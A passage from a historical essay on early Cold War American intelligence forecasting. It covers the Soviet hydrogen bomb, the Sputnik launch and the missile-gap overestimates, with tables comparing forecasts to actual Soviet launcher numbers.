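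Knowing that the fuel was compressed might not have been enough to reveal the design. In *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Swedish physicist De Geer (1991) noted that American scientists reported in 1955 that they had found new elements in Mike's debris. From published data, he calculated that the fuel had been compressed to roughly 100 times its normal density. Yet outsiders did not work out the two-stage design for more than 20 years, because the hard part was how to achieve the compression. De Geer thought leftover plutonium from the fission bomb was a better clue. If that bomb had been next to the fusion fuel, the neutrons would have destroyed nearly all its plutonium, so any that survived suggests that the two were apart. A laboratory must examine the debris within the first few weeks, while it can still tell how much plutonium came from the uranium casing.

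Soviet scientists had no such sample. They later said they had bungled collecting Mike's fallout. *Weekly Document* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, treats this as a convenient claim for people who wanted credit for the idea, but a secret report written at the time supports it. In that report, Kurchatov and colleagues recorded that Soviet scientists caught Mike's debris only in March 1953, four months after the explosion, and collected about a hundredth of the radioactivity needed for a full isotopic analysis. The first systematic Soviet study of American fallout began in March 1954. In their report of February 1955, the scientists concluded that three of that year's American bombs resembled their own layered bomb of 1953. Those three bombs were two-stage weapons, so Soviet scientists were evidently not working out the design from the debris.

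The Soviet designers seem to have learned more from the size of the explosions. In December 1952, after news of Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, ordered every effort put into the layered bomb. A year later the designers gave up on their version of the classical Super. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a bomb in which gases from a fission explosion would compress a separate fusion stage, but they and their colleagues doubted that it would work. On 1 March the United States exploded another very powerful device, Bravo. Goncharov writes that this convinced the Soviet designers that an efficient large bomb was possible. Since the other designs had failed, it had to have two stages. In March or April they thought of using radiation for the compression.

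Goncharov took part in the work and had a stake in who got credit for it, and he found no document from the weeks of the discovery. The earliest surviving account is a progress report from August 1954. Wellerstein and Geist nevertheless think the design was independent. They note that even after developing their bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American ones worked the same way. Sakharov later became a dissident, so the security services would have been glad to credit their spies instead. The Soviet designers probably found the method themselves, knowing from the American explosions that one existed.

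### Could the United States have waited?

In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer had advised the Atomic Energy Commission against building the hydrogen bomb, although it put the chance of success within five years at better than even. It thought the stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway. Truman overruled the committee. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that its advice had been right.

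York imagined that the United States had followed the advice and that the Soviet Union had still tested its layered bomb in August 1953. The Americans would have detected the fusion and, in alarm, started a crash programme. With better computers than in 1950 and some experience of boosting, they would have tested a two-stage bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its own in November 1955, as it did in reality, and a difference of a few months would have given neither side much advantage. York thought it more likely that Soviet scientists would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have had the Mike test as evidence that a better design existed. In the meantime, the United States would have had many atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton fission bomb that matched the Soviet device.

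York's case depends on the August 1953 device being less than a two-stage superbomb. A research note, *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, later published Soviet test data that support this. Goncharov's history also helps York in one respect, because it reports that Soviet leaders put off a decision to build the bomb until Truman announced the American programme. American restraint might therefore have delayed even the layered bomb.

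Advocates of the hydrogen bomb had replied in 1949 that the Soviet Union would eventually succeed, and that forgoing the weapon meant choosing to become a second-class power. Goncharov's history also gives this argument some support. Sakharov suggested using an atomic bomb to compress the layered bomb in January 1949, and the search for a practical way to do it began in 1952, before the Mike test. The Soviet Union also arranged in 1950 to produce lithium-6, the best ingredient for fusion fuel, whereas the United States began building its plant only in May 1952. York assumed that American industry would have turned a successful test into a stockpile faster, but this is doubtful if the United States had started even later.

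York's argument depends only partly on these dates. If a large stock of atomic bombs was enough to deter an attack, a Soviet lead of a year or two in hydrogen bombs would not have mattered much. Those who thought the Soviet Union could have used such a lead to intimidate the United States had reason to reject his conclusion even if they accepted his dates.

### Judging the June 1953 estimate

On a strict reading, NIE-65 was correct. The agencies had largely ruled out a full-scale test before mid-1954 of a bomb based on Fuchs's disclosures. The device tested in August 1953 was a layered bomb that Soviet scientists had invented themselves, and the agencies had allowed that independent work might lead to tests by mid-1954. Its yield of 400 kilotons was within the range they thought the Soviet Union could probably achieve. The two-stage test came seventeen months after mid-1954.

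The estimate was much weaker as a warning. The agencies discussed Fuchs's route first and in most detail, perhaps because it was the one they knew about. They also allowed for further espionage, and they called independent work a "possibility" without giving odds. Almost any Soviet test could have fit one of these statements, so the estimate was hard to prove wrong but gave officials little help in deciding what to prepare for.

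The statement that there was no evidence could also mislead. Truman had announced the American programme publicly, and Moscow had strong reasons to follow. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst was therefore 80 per cent confident that a Soviet programme existed, and thought American intelligence had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing it before a test. Finding nothing should then have lowered that confidence only to 78 per cent. With the information they already had, the agencies could have given a better estimate by writing that a Soviet programme was likely and that they did not expect to see it.

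## Sputnik: expected by analysts, a shock to the public

American intelligence agencies forecast the first Soviet satellite better than they had forecast either Soviet bomb. Sputnik, an aluminium sphere 22 inches across, went into orbit on 4 October 1957. It circled the earth about every 100 minutes and sent out a steady radio beep. Seven months earlier, the agencies had judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite in 1957 and would probably try hard to be first. But the forecast was secret, and many newspapers and members of Congress treated the launch as both a national defeat and an intelligence failure.

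### Forecasts from 1954 to March 1957

The United States and the Soviet Union planned their satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific research programme run by nearly 70 countries from July 1957 to December 1958. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), CIA analyst Ryan and CIA historian Keeley reconstruct what American officials expected of the Soviet effort.

| Date | Source | Judgment |
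|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1954 | Memorandum by Richard Bissell, CIA | A small satellite is almost certainly feasible within three years |
| 20 December 1955 | National Intelligence Estimate | The Soviet Union could have a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI) | It could launch in late 1956 or early 1957 if it spared no cost or effort |
| 6 October 1956 | Memorandum by Herbert Scoville, head of OSI | It could orbit a small satellite in early 1957 and will try hard to be first |
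| 12 March 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | It could orbit a satellite in 1957 and will probably try hard to be first |
| 5 July 1957 | Letter from Allen Dulles, Director of Central Intelligence | The evidence is too thin to give a probability for any date |

Bissell's three-year period ended ten days before Sputnik's launch. However, he was writing about feasibility, and he thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to launch a satellite. He wanted the United States to go first and warned that a Soviet satellite could be a serious threat if Washington had not prepared for it.

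The agencies had very little direct evidence for their December 1955 estimate. Besides general signs of Soviet missile activity, the CIA (1955) and its partners relied on what they thought Soviet industry could do in related fields, and they extrapolated from American missile work. The extrapolation was mirror-imaging again, but it did little harm, probably because the two countries were at a similar stage.

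Soviet scientists also talked about their plans, sometimes very openly. In January 1955 Radio Moscow announced that a launch might come fairly soon, according to NASA's history of the American satellite project. That April the Soviet government announced a commission on space travel, and in September 1956 it formally said it would launch satellites during the Geophysical Year. But in April 1956 the CIA learned that Leonid Sedov, whom it took to be the programme's leading scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready in time. CIA staff could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax.

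OSI's dates for a Soviet satellite, late 1956 and early 1957, were too early. Scoville gave the early 1957 date in a memorandum that the CIA released as *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program (NSC 5520)* (1956), without the earlier condition that the Soviet Union spare no effort. The rocket that carried Sputnik did not fly successfully until 21 August 1957, so the Soviet Union almost certainly could not have orbited anything that spring. Nobody counted this as an error, since the lack of a launch could have meant that the Soviet Union had chosen to wait.

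The agencies' March estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), used the looser phrase "in 1957" for the satellite's date. The agencies based this date on the overlap between satellites and long-range missiles, and noted that a satellite would also need a small, long-lasting power supply. They admitted that they had no direct evidence of a Soviet intercontinental missile and that "positive intelligence is minimal" on the whole subject. Their correct date for the satellite therefore depended on a rocket they had only inferred.

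### Signs of a launch

Better evidence arrived within weeks. On 5 and 11 April 1957 the CIA circulated reports that the Soviet Union seemed to be preparing to launch a missile or a satellite. Ryan and Keeley write that Dulles briefed Eisenhower on 10 May with new U-2 evidence from Tyuratam. The U-2 evidence is doubtful, because David dates the first U-2 photographs of the site to 5 August. Dulles was more likely relying on radio intercepts.

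In its introduction to papers it released in 2017, the CIA states that OSI reported in June 1957 that a satellite launch was imminent. Documents from the time are less definite. The title of an OSI article of 27 June referred to preparations for an "early launching", but the analysts did not treat a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come "in the next few months" as definite. On 5 July Dulles wrote to Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that information about the timing was "very sketchy". He mentioned one possible date, 17 September, the centenary of the birth of a founder of Soviet rocketry, and gave reasons to doubt it.

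By 17 July the CIA had a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague "we will launch it [the satellite] this September or October", which proved correct. Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, later claimed that by May her unit had the angle of launch and a date between 20 September and 4 October. When she urged Colonel Jack White, the head of OSI's missile division, to circulate the information, he refused because it came from Soviet sources and he did not believe them.

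Page was speaking years afterwards and got the day of the anniversary slightly wrong, and Ryan and Keeley found no report of the date earlier than the one from July. But OSI did send her unit a letter of commendation that called its information "essential and indispensable", so her story is probably at least partly true. White's suspicion was understandable too, because analysts had many contradictory Soviet remarks and could not tell which were reliable until the launch. On 30 September the CIA circulated another remark, by a Soviet delegate at a scientific conference in Washington, that the satellite was still being tested. Readers would have concluded that no launch was near, but Sputnik went up four days later.

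A few hours before the launch, Scoville told a presidential committee on scientists and engineers that a Soviet announcement at any time "wouldn't surprise us". The CIA also had signs that something was about to be launched from Tyuratam, but it could not definitely connect them with a satellite, and American officials learned that it was one when Moscow announced it.

### What the agencies had predicted

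In May 1958 a CIA estimator finished *A Study of National Intelligence Estimates on the USSR 1950-1957*, a candid review of his office's record. He recalled that his colleagues had been very proud when the satellite appeared in the year they had named. "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite," he added, in a passage that Ryan and Keeley quote. The agencies had estimated only when the Soviet Union would be able to launch one. Their estimate would have been just as correct if the Soviets had waited until 1958, so the October 1957 launch is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it looks.

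He was perhaps a little hard on his colleagues. They had also judged that the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to be first, and the United States did not expect to launch its own satellite before 1958. The agencies did not combine these two points explicitly, but a reader who did could have concluded that a Soviet launch in late 1957 was quite likely.

They also knew their evidence was weak. In a post-mortem on the March estimate, which David dates to 21 March 1957, they found that they had relied "more on educated guesses than on hard facts". Six months later, the committee responsible for improving the collection of missile intelligence reported little progress.

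The estimators later became less modest. When Senator Thomas Dodd complained in 1969 that the agencies had had no advance information about Sputnik, Abbot Smith replied in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He conceded that Dodd might be right about the collection of evidence, but praised the estimates as good judgment from "very scanty information". Smith may also have written the 1958 review, since he mentions having once tried to score all the estimates and given up.

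According to the National Security Council's minutes of 10 October 1957, six days after the launch, Dulles said that Sputnik had not come as a surprise, because the agencies had estimated the previous November that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite at any time after November 1957. His account does not match the written forecasts, which all allowed for an earlier launch. If Dulles was quoting a real estimate, Sputnik was launched a month before the earliest date it gave.

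At the same meeting Quarles said that Soviet long-range rocketry was "even more advanced than the competence with which we had credited them". Dulles put the satellite's weight at between 165 and 185 pounds, and Eisenhower passed on a Soviet academician's remark that somebody in America had misplaced a decimal point. Sputnik did weigh about 184 pounds, far more than any satellite the United States was then building. In January Dulles had told the Council that he had no firm information about the size of the Soviet satellites, and officials who expected a satellite had not necessarily expected one so heavy.

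Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure. But when the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published David's documents in 2020, it counted the Sputnik launches among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence had missed.

Each side is right about a different kind of surprise. The agencies gave good strategic warning, since they named the right year and told the President, but they gave no useful tactical warning and could not detect the launch when it happened. Both sides also overstate their case. Ryan and Keeley write that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957, but in July Dulles had told Quarles that his analysts could not give a probability. The other side's word, "missed", is too strong for an event that analysts had been discussing for two years.

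### Why Washington did not hurry

Eisenhower's advisers had warned him of the harm a Soviet first would do. *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955), the National Security Council policy known as NSC 5520, stated that the first nation to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". In an annex, Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's special assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower approved the programme in May 1955. Hagerty (1955), in *Statement by James C. Hagerty*, announced it to the press that July as the American contribution to the Geophysical Year. The Soviet government announced its own plan shortly afterwards.

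That autumn the administration chose the Naval Research Laboratory's Vanguard as the launch rocket over the Army's proposal to use its Redstone missile. Redstone already existed and could have been ready in 1957. Vanguard would carry better instruments, but two of its stages were still under development and it would not be ready until 1958. The administration wanted the satellite to look peaceful and scientific, and Vanguard was unclassified. It also wanted to keep foreigners from seeing military rockets and to avoid delaying the missile programme. Karl Weber, who wrote the CIA's internal history of OSI, was exasperated by the choice and called Vanguard a plan to "reinvent the wheel".

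The administration had another reason for preferring a scientific satellite. No rule settled whether a country could object to a satellite passing overhead, as it could to an aircraft. NSC 5520 also recommended developing reconnaissance satellites, which would have to cross the Soviet Union to be useful. If a harmless research satellite crossed every country first and nobody protested, later satellites would have a precedent. Eisenhower called this principle freedom of space. Historians still disagree about how much it influenced the choice of rocket, but after the launch, on 10 October, Quarles told the Council that the Soviets had "proved very helpful", because Sputnik had flown over practically every nation and none had complained.

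On the question of overflight, losing the race did the United States no harm and may have helped it. The Soviet government had sent its own satellite over American territory, so it could hardly object when an American one flew over the Soviet Union. The public did not see this benefit because Eisenhower could not explain it without discussing reconnaissance.

By 1957 the administration was more worried about the satellite's cost than its launch date. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 10 May 1957, five months before Sputnik, the estimated cost had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million. Eisenhower complained that the scientists were "gold-plating" the satellite with instruments before anyone had shown that they could put one into orbit. The Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, said the programme had "too many promoters and no bankers". Dulles warned that if the Soviet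 Union orbited a satellite and the United States did not even try, Moscow would have a propaganda weapon. The Council agreed to continue the programme without making it more elaborate.

At the May meeting, Eisenhower said that national prestige depended on getting a satellite into orbit, not on what it carried. This was a good argument for launching something small and simple on the Army's rocket, but the released minutes record no such proposal. When the Defense Department told the Army to go ahead in November 1957, the Army put Explorer 1 into orbit 12 weeks later. Twelve weeks from the May meeting would have been early August. The Army might have needed somewhat longer in the spring, because it kept preparing between May and November, but if it had been given approval then, it could plausibly have launched before Sputnik.

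More intelligence would probably not have changed the decision. Scoville thought it might have. In a 1961 lecture to CIA trainees, he said his office had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had too few facts to make officials act. The 1958 review likewise said that the agencies' sound judgments of Soviet science had "lacked impact". Ryan and Keeley doubt that harder facts would have moved Eisenhower, and the May minutes support them. Eisenhower did not dispute that the Soviet Union might go first, but he thought this mattered less than good science and an undisturbed missile programme.

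The intelligence historian Vince Houghton told Code and Dagger, for *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), that it is unclear whether Eisenhower foresaw the effect on public opinion, and that his grasp of the "bigger picture" may have kept him from seeing it. Houghton was generally sceptical of the CIA's account because agencies sometimes publish such histories to protect themselves. His caution is reasonable, but the forecasts and the minutes date from before the launch, so the CIA did not invent its warnings afterwards.

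Very few people in Congress knew of the forecasts, so the rest had no reason to think that anyone had expected Sputnik. In 1956 and 1957 the CIA briefed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on Soviet missiles five times and the Senate Armed Services Committee three times. A CIA official who checked the records in January 1958 found no mention of the satellite estimate in any of these briefings, but said someone might have raised it at a session without a written record. Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members completely informed. Dulles agreed, joking that the agency had not told them the exact day.

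### The public reaction

The Soviet Union had announced its plans more than once, so secrecy cannot fully explain the public's surprise. On the morning of the launch, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's rocket research for the Geophysical Year. Most Americans had no reason to follow such announcements, and those who followed them could dismiss them as boasting, as Colonel White had done despite having far better information.

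Within two days the *New York Times* was reporting complaints from members of Congress about cuts in missile spending. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, called for a special session of Congress and a "missile czar". When Eisenhower promised that the American satellite would be scientifically better, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suggested that it might have chrome trim and automatic windscreen wipers. William Minshall, an Ohio congressman from Eisenhower's own Republican Party, said the CIA had been "asleep at the switch". When newspapers learned in November of Scoville's remark on the day of the launch, one mocked it as the CIA's "foresight".

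This is good evidence of alarm among politicians and journalists but weaker evidence about everyone else, because the Democrats had an interest in embarrassing a Republican president and alarming stories sell newspapers. Writers who describe a national panic often rely on the same headlines and speeches.

The administration tried to calm the public. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen Dulles's brother, responded to what *One Small Ball in the Air* (American Spacecraft) calls "mounting public alarm" by writing that the satellite's importance "should not be exaggerated". On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He admitted that the United States could already have launched a satellite if it had merged the project with its military programmes, and insisted that the country had never been in a race. He also said that he knew of no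 reason why the scientists should have urged him to go first. That was awkward given the paper he had approved in 1955, which he could not quote because it was secret.

Eisenhower had better reasons for calm than he could give in public. In November Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, and he refused. He could have prepared the public earlier, without revealing secrets, by drawing attention to what Soviet scientists were saying. Instead the White House announced plans for an American satellite in 1955 and then let the Soviet Union launch one first. Eisenhower seems to have partly seen the danger in May 1957, when he told the Council that the lesson of the programme was to avoid bragging before it had succeeded.

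Foreign reactions worried officials too. Christian Herter, the Acting Secretary of State, told the Council on 10 October that the first reports were "pretty somber". He said America's allies were mostly holding firm, but even the best of them wanted assurance that the Soviet Union had not surpassed the United States. Harold Stassen, who advised Eisenhower on disarmament, thought that diplomats at the United Nations were already calming down. A confidential White House report of 16 October described Iranian officials as too embarrassed to discuss the satellite comfortably with Americans. According to the report, people with little scientific knowledge were the most impressed.

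A second Sputnik, carrying a dog, followed on 3 November. The launch team had to postpone the first American attempt, due on 4 December. According to the National Security Council's minutes of 5 December 1957, John Foster Dulles begged his colleagues to stop announcing launch times until a satellite was safely in orbit. This was already Soviet practice. On 6 December the Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press.

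A new capability usually does its harm whether or not anyone foresaw it. Sputnik was an exception because much of the damage to American prestige came from the public's astonishment. The satellite itself was harmless, and although its rocket mattered militarily, Moscow's announcement of a successful missile test in August had caused much less alarm. The correct forecasts did nothing to reduce the astonishment because so few people had heard them.

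### New agencies and new money

At first Eisenhower tried to leave the satellite programme alone. On 10 October he told the Council that everyone should say "we have a plan--a good plan" and stick to it. Arthur Larson, one of his advisers, asked whether the United States should try to achieve the next great breakthrough first, perhaps by putting a man in orbit or reaching the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not set out to beat the Russians in every branch of science.

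This position lasted about three months. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that on 22 January 1958 the Council decided to put satellites of "key political, scientific, psychological or military import" among the country's highest-priority programmes, alongside its long-range missiles. The decision replaced any part of NSC 5520 that conflicted with it. Officials had foreseen the satellite, but its effect on their own policy surprised them.

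Two lasting agencies and an education law followed in 1958. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage its space projects and other advanced research, which the rival armed services had been running separately. In July Eisenhower signed the law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency that opened on 1 October and took over Vanguard. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided loans for students and federal money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

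These measures addressed problems other than bad forecasting. ARPA dealt with quarrels between the military services, and the education act with a fear that Soviet schools were producing better scientists. NASA kept the division between civilian and military space work that had led Eisenhower to choose Vanguard. He still did not favor a race with the Soviets. In March 1958 he endorsed a report by his new science advisers that, in the words of a summary attached to the National Security Council's minutes, recommended a "cautiously measured pace" in space.

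Federal aid to education and a larger space programme already had supporters before October 1957, and Sputnik gave them a majority in Congress. If Eisenhower had prepared the public, Congress would probably have approved less, and approved it later, though it is hard to know how much less.

The CIA also made changes, although its forecast had been right. A panel of missile experts reviewed OSI's work and told Dulles that the United States was two to three years behind the Soviet Union in ballistic missile experience. This gap seriously handicapped analysts who had been extrapolating from American experience. The panel advised the CIA to hire more technical experts and talk directly to American missile manufacturers. The agency's leaders set up a Guided Missiles Task Force that brought together its analysts, engineers and spies.

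## Soviet long-range missiles and Khrushchev's exaggerations

The rocket that carried Sputnik was also the first Soviet ICBM, and its success led American intelligence to overestimate the Soviet missile force, the opposite of its mistake about the atomic bomb. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four. Fear of those missiles influenced an American presidential election and the size of American forces, upsetting plans much as the Soviet atomic test had.

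### The bomber gap

The agencies had already made a similar mistake about aircraft. In 1955 the Soviet Union showed its new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display over Moscow. The same ten aircraft apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Since part of any bomber fleet is always out of service, analysts inferred a total of up to 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* (1996), the ten were probably the only Bisons in existence.

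Analysts expected the Soviet Union to follow the American path and build a large fleet of jet bombers. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1957–1962* (1957) lowered the estimate of the existing force but still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960. By February 1960 the agencies had cut that forecast to 135. Soviet planners apparently disliked the Bison bomber, built fewer than 100 and chose to concentrate on missiles. The display helped mislead the analysts, but their larger error was assuming that the Soviet Union would want to mass-produce heavy bombers because it could.

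### From first flight to deployed missile

The CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (December 1955) estimated that the Soviet Union could have an ICBM ready for series production in 1960 or 1961. In March 1957, the CIA and its partner agencies gave the same years for a first unit with missiles ready to use. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM on 21 August 1957.

The agencies did very well at forecasting when the Soviets would have an operational capability, although their estimate looked about three years off when compared with the date of the first flight. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter 1975), lists no operational Soviet launchers in January 1960 and four by the middle of that year.

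By then the agencies had long since abandoned the forecast. In December 1957, after the August flight and two Sputniks, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate numbered SNIE 11-10-57, defined a first operational capability as ten prototype missiles with trained units at finished launch sites. The agencies now expected this between mid-1958 and mid-1959, but the Soviet Union did not have ten ICBMs on launchers until some time after mid-1961. They had replaced a good forecast with one at least two years too early, apparently because they assumed from a successful test that every later stage would also go quickly.

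The analysts had little evidence of such haste. They knew of four launches from Tyuratam, two of which had carried the Sputniks. The Joint Staff's representative thought the other two had mainly been rehearsals for the satellites, and that testing of a specific ICBM had not yet begun. His colleagues thought this made little practical difference, because early flights would test much the same things in either case. They were also impressed by Kapustin Yar, the test site for shorter-range missiles, where Soviet crews had fired 22 missiles in August alone. They concluded that the ICBM had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme.

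The agencies added that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or at most three years. In a footnote to their next missile estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* of August 1958, they explained that they had picked these numbers arbitrarily to illustrate Soviet capacity. But in the December estimate they had defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles and written that the Soviet Union would seek one as rapidly as possible. Combined with the timetable, this amounted to a forecast of 500 missiles by mid-1962 at the latest, although nobody had seen a factory or launch site preparing for such a force. In November 1958 the CIA (1958) described the Soviet ICBM threat up to that point as "largely psychological in nature".

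### What the agencies expected and what the Soviet Union built

Soviet ICBM testing then went more slowly than the Director of Central Intelligence's panel of missile experts had expected. The panel, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, had predicted 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by the time it met again in August. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, though it still thought that as many as 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962.

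In February 1960 the agencies approved NIE 11-8-59, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), in which they tried to work out how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be confident of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. That would take a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one, so they estimated that it would have 140 to 200 by then. Parkinson and Potter report that the agencies based the lower figure on the output of one plant and the higher figure on the output of two.

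The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had. The actual numbers come from later CIA analysis rather than Soviet records. The mid-1961 figures for the August 1960 estimate come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

| Estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957, as possible | 100 or more | – | 500 or more | – |
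| August 1958, as possible | 100 during 1960 | – | 500 in 1961 or 1962 | – |
| February 1960, majority | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | A few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
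| June 1961, Air Force | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | – | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | – | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The majority's forecasts of February 1960 were at least 35 times too high for mid-1961 but only four or five times too high for mid-1963, although forecasts usually become less accurate further into the future. The Soviet Union built hardly any launchers for its first ICBM, the SS-6, but deployed the next model in quantity.

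In February 1960 the Air Force dissented about the later years; its figure for mid-1961 lay within the majority's range. Its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be content with only enough missiles to deter an attack. By August the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, so the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes and recorded which one each agency preferred.

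Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate and remark that these supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, which had its own bombers and missiles to pay for, gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Their numbers turned out to be closest to the truth, but this may reflect their interests as well as their judgment, because in February even they had expected 140 missiles by mid-1961.

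The argument had also become political. Early in 1960 the Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. A year earlier his predecessor had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three missiles for every American one. Senator Lyndon Johnson, whose committees questioned Allen Dulles on 29 January, wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the agencies also had better evidence, and they did now know that testing was slow. But much of the fall in the estimate from 500 missiles to 200 probably came from the switch to judging intentions, so the senators had some reason to be suspicious.

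### Khrushchev's claims

The Soviet announcement of the August 1957 test was true. That November, Nikita Khrushchev told the American journalist Henry Shapiro that nobody could stop Soviet missiles. He proposed a "peaceful rocket contest just like a rifle-shooting match", according to Time's *Shooting Match*. On 5 February 1959 he said that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". On 11 October 1960, when the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers, he told the United Nations that his country was producing rockets "like sausages that come out of an automatic machine", in the translation in Time's *The Thunderer Departs*.

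Khrushchev could exaggerate freely because Sputnik had shown that the Soviet Union really did have a very powerful rocket. In December 1957 the American intelligence agencies observed that Soviet announcements of such achievements had generally been accurate. His later claims were about numbers of missiles, which foreigners could not check because the country was closed.

Some of his boasts were also close to the truth. At the United Nations he spoke of rockets in general, and the Soviet Union was deploying shorter-range ones in large numbers. In the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies credited it with 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could fly 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, most of them within range of Western Europe. In another speech about his trip, Khrushchev claimed to have nuclear-powered submarines armed with rockets.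 Time's *Last Words* reports that American experts were inclined to believe him. In August the agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union would have no such submarines before mid-1961, but by June 1961 they thought some might enter service that year.

Khrushchev's claims persuaded some analysts. In June 1959 Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, two of the CIA's leading missile specialists, accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing ICBMs. But Khrushchev cannot have caused the original overestimate, because the agencies had raised the possibility of 500 missiles fourteen months before he claimed mass production. Parkinson and Potter put more weight on the continued testing of the SS-6, which led analysts to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. Khrushchev's statements probably made that assumption harder to give up.

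### Why finding nothing proved so little

By early 1960 analysts had been looking for Soviet ICBM bases for more than two years without finding one. Dulles ordered a new review after the Senate hearing. The Air Force had its own long list of suspected sites. The chairman of the missile intelligence committee was an Air Force colonel, but he had to demand the evidence from his own service in writing. By April a working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and it doubted or rejected the rest.

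Air Force officers thought American intelligence was simply missing the evidence, since U-2s had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Proctor and Inlow agreed that the gaps in coverage could explain the lack of photographs, but they thought a large programme should have left other traces. Inlow estimated from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief went further and argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led his colleagues into "unrealistic over-estimation".

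How much a failed search proves depends on how much ground it covered and how many sites there were to find. If sites are scattered at random, and analysts recognise every site they photograph, then

chance of finding none = (share of the area not photographed)^(number of sites)

In a hypothetical case where the Soviet Union had ten launch complexes and American aircraft had photographed 15 per cent of the areas suitable for them, there would be a 20 per cent chance of finding none. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence against a large force. If the photographs covered half the area, the chance of missing all ten would fall to about 1 in 1,000, but if there were only two complexes, the chance of missing both would still be 25 per cent. As coverage widened, analysts could therefore rule out hundreds of missiles well before they could rule out a handful.

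Real searches were harder than this because the Soviet Union did not choose its sites at random and analysts were not sure what a finished base would look like. When the agencies approved the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* in June 1961, they still had not confirmed any launch site beyond the test range. They nevertheless estimated 50 to 100 launchers at 10 to 15 complexes, based on their sense of the programme's pace and a judgment about "what we are likely to have missed". State Department intelligence thought there were 75 to 125 launchers, and possibly as many as 200.

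The agencies probably estimated high because they feared that too low a figure might leave American bombers exposed to a surprise attack on their bases, while too high a figure would waste money. They had also predicted the Soviet atomic bomb too late.

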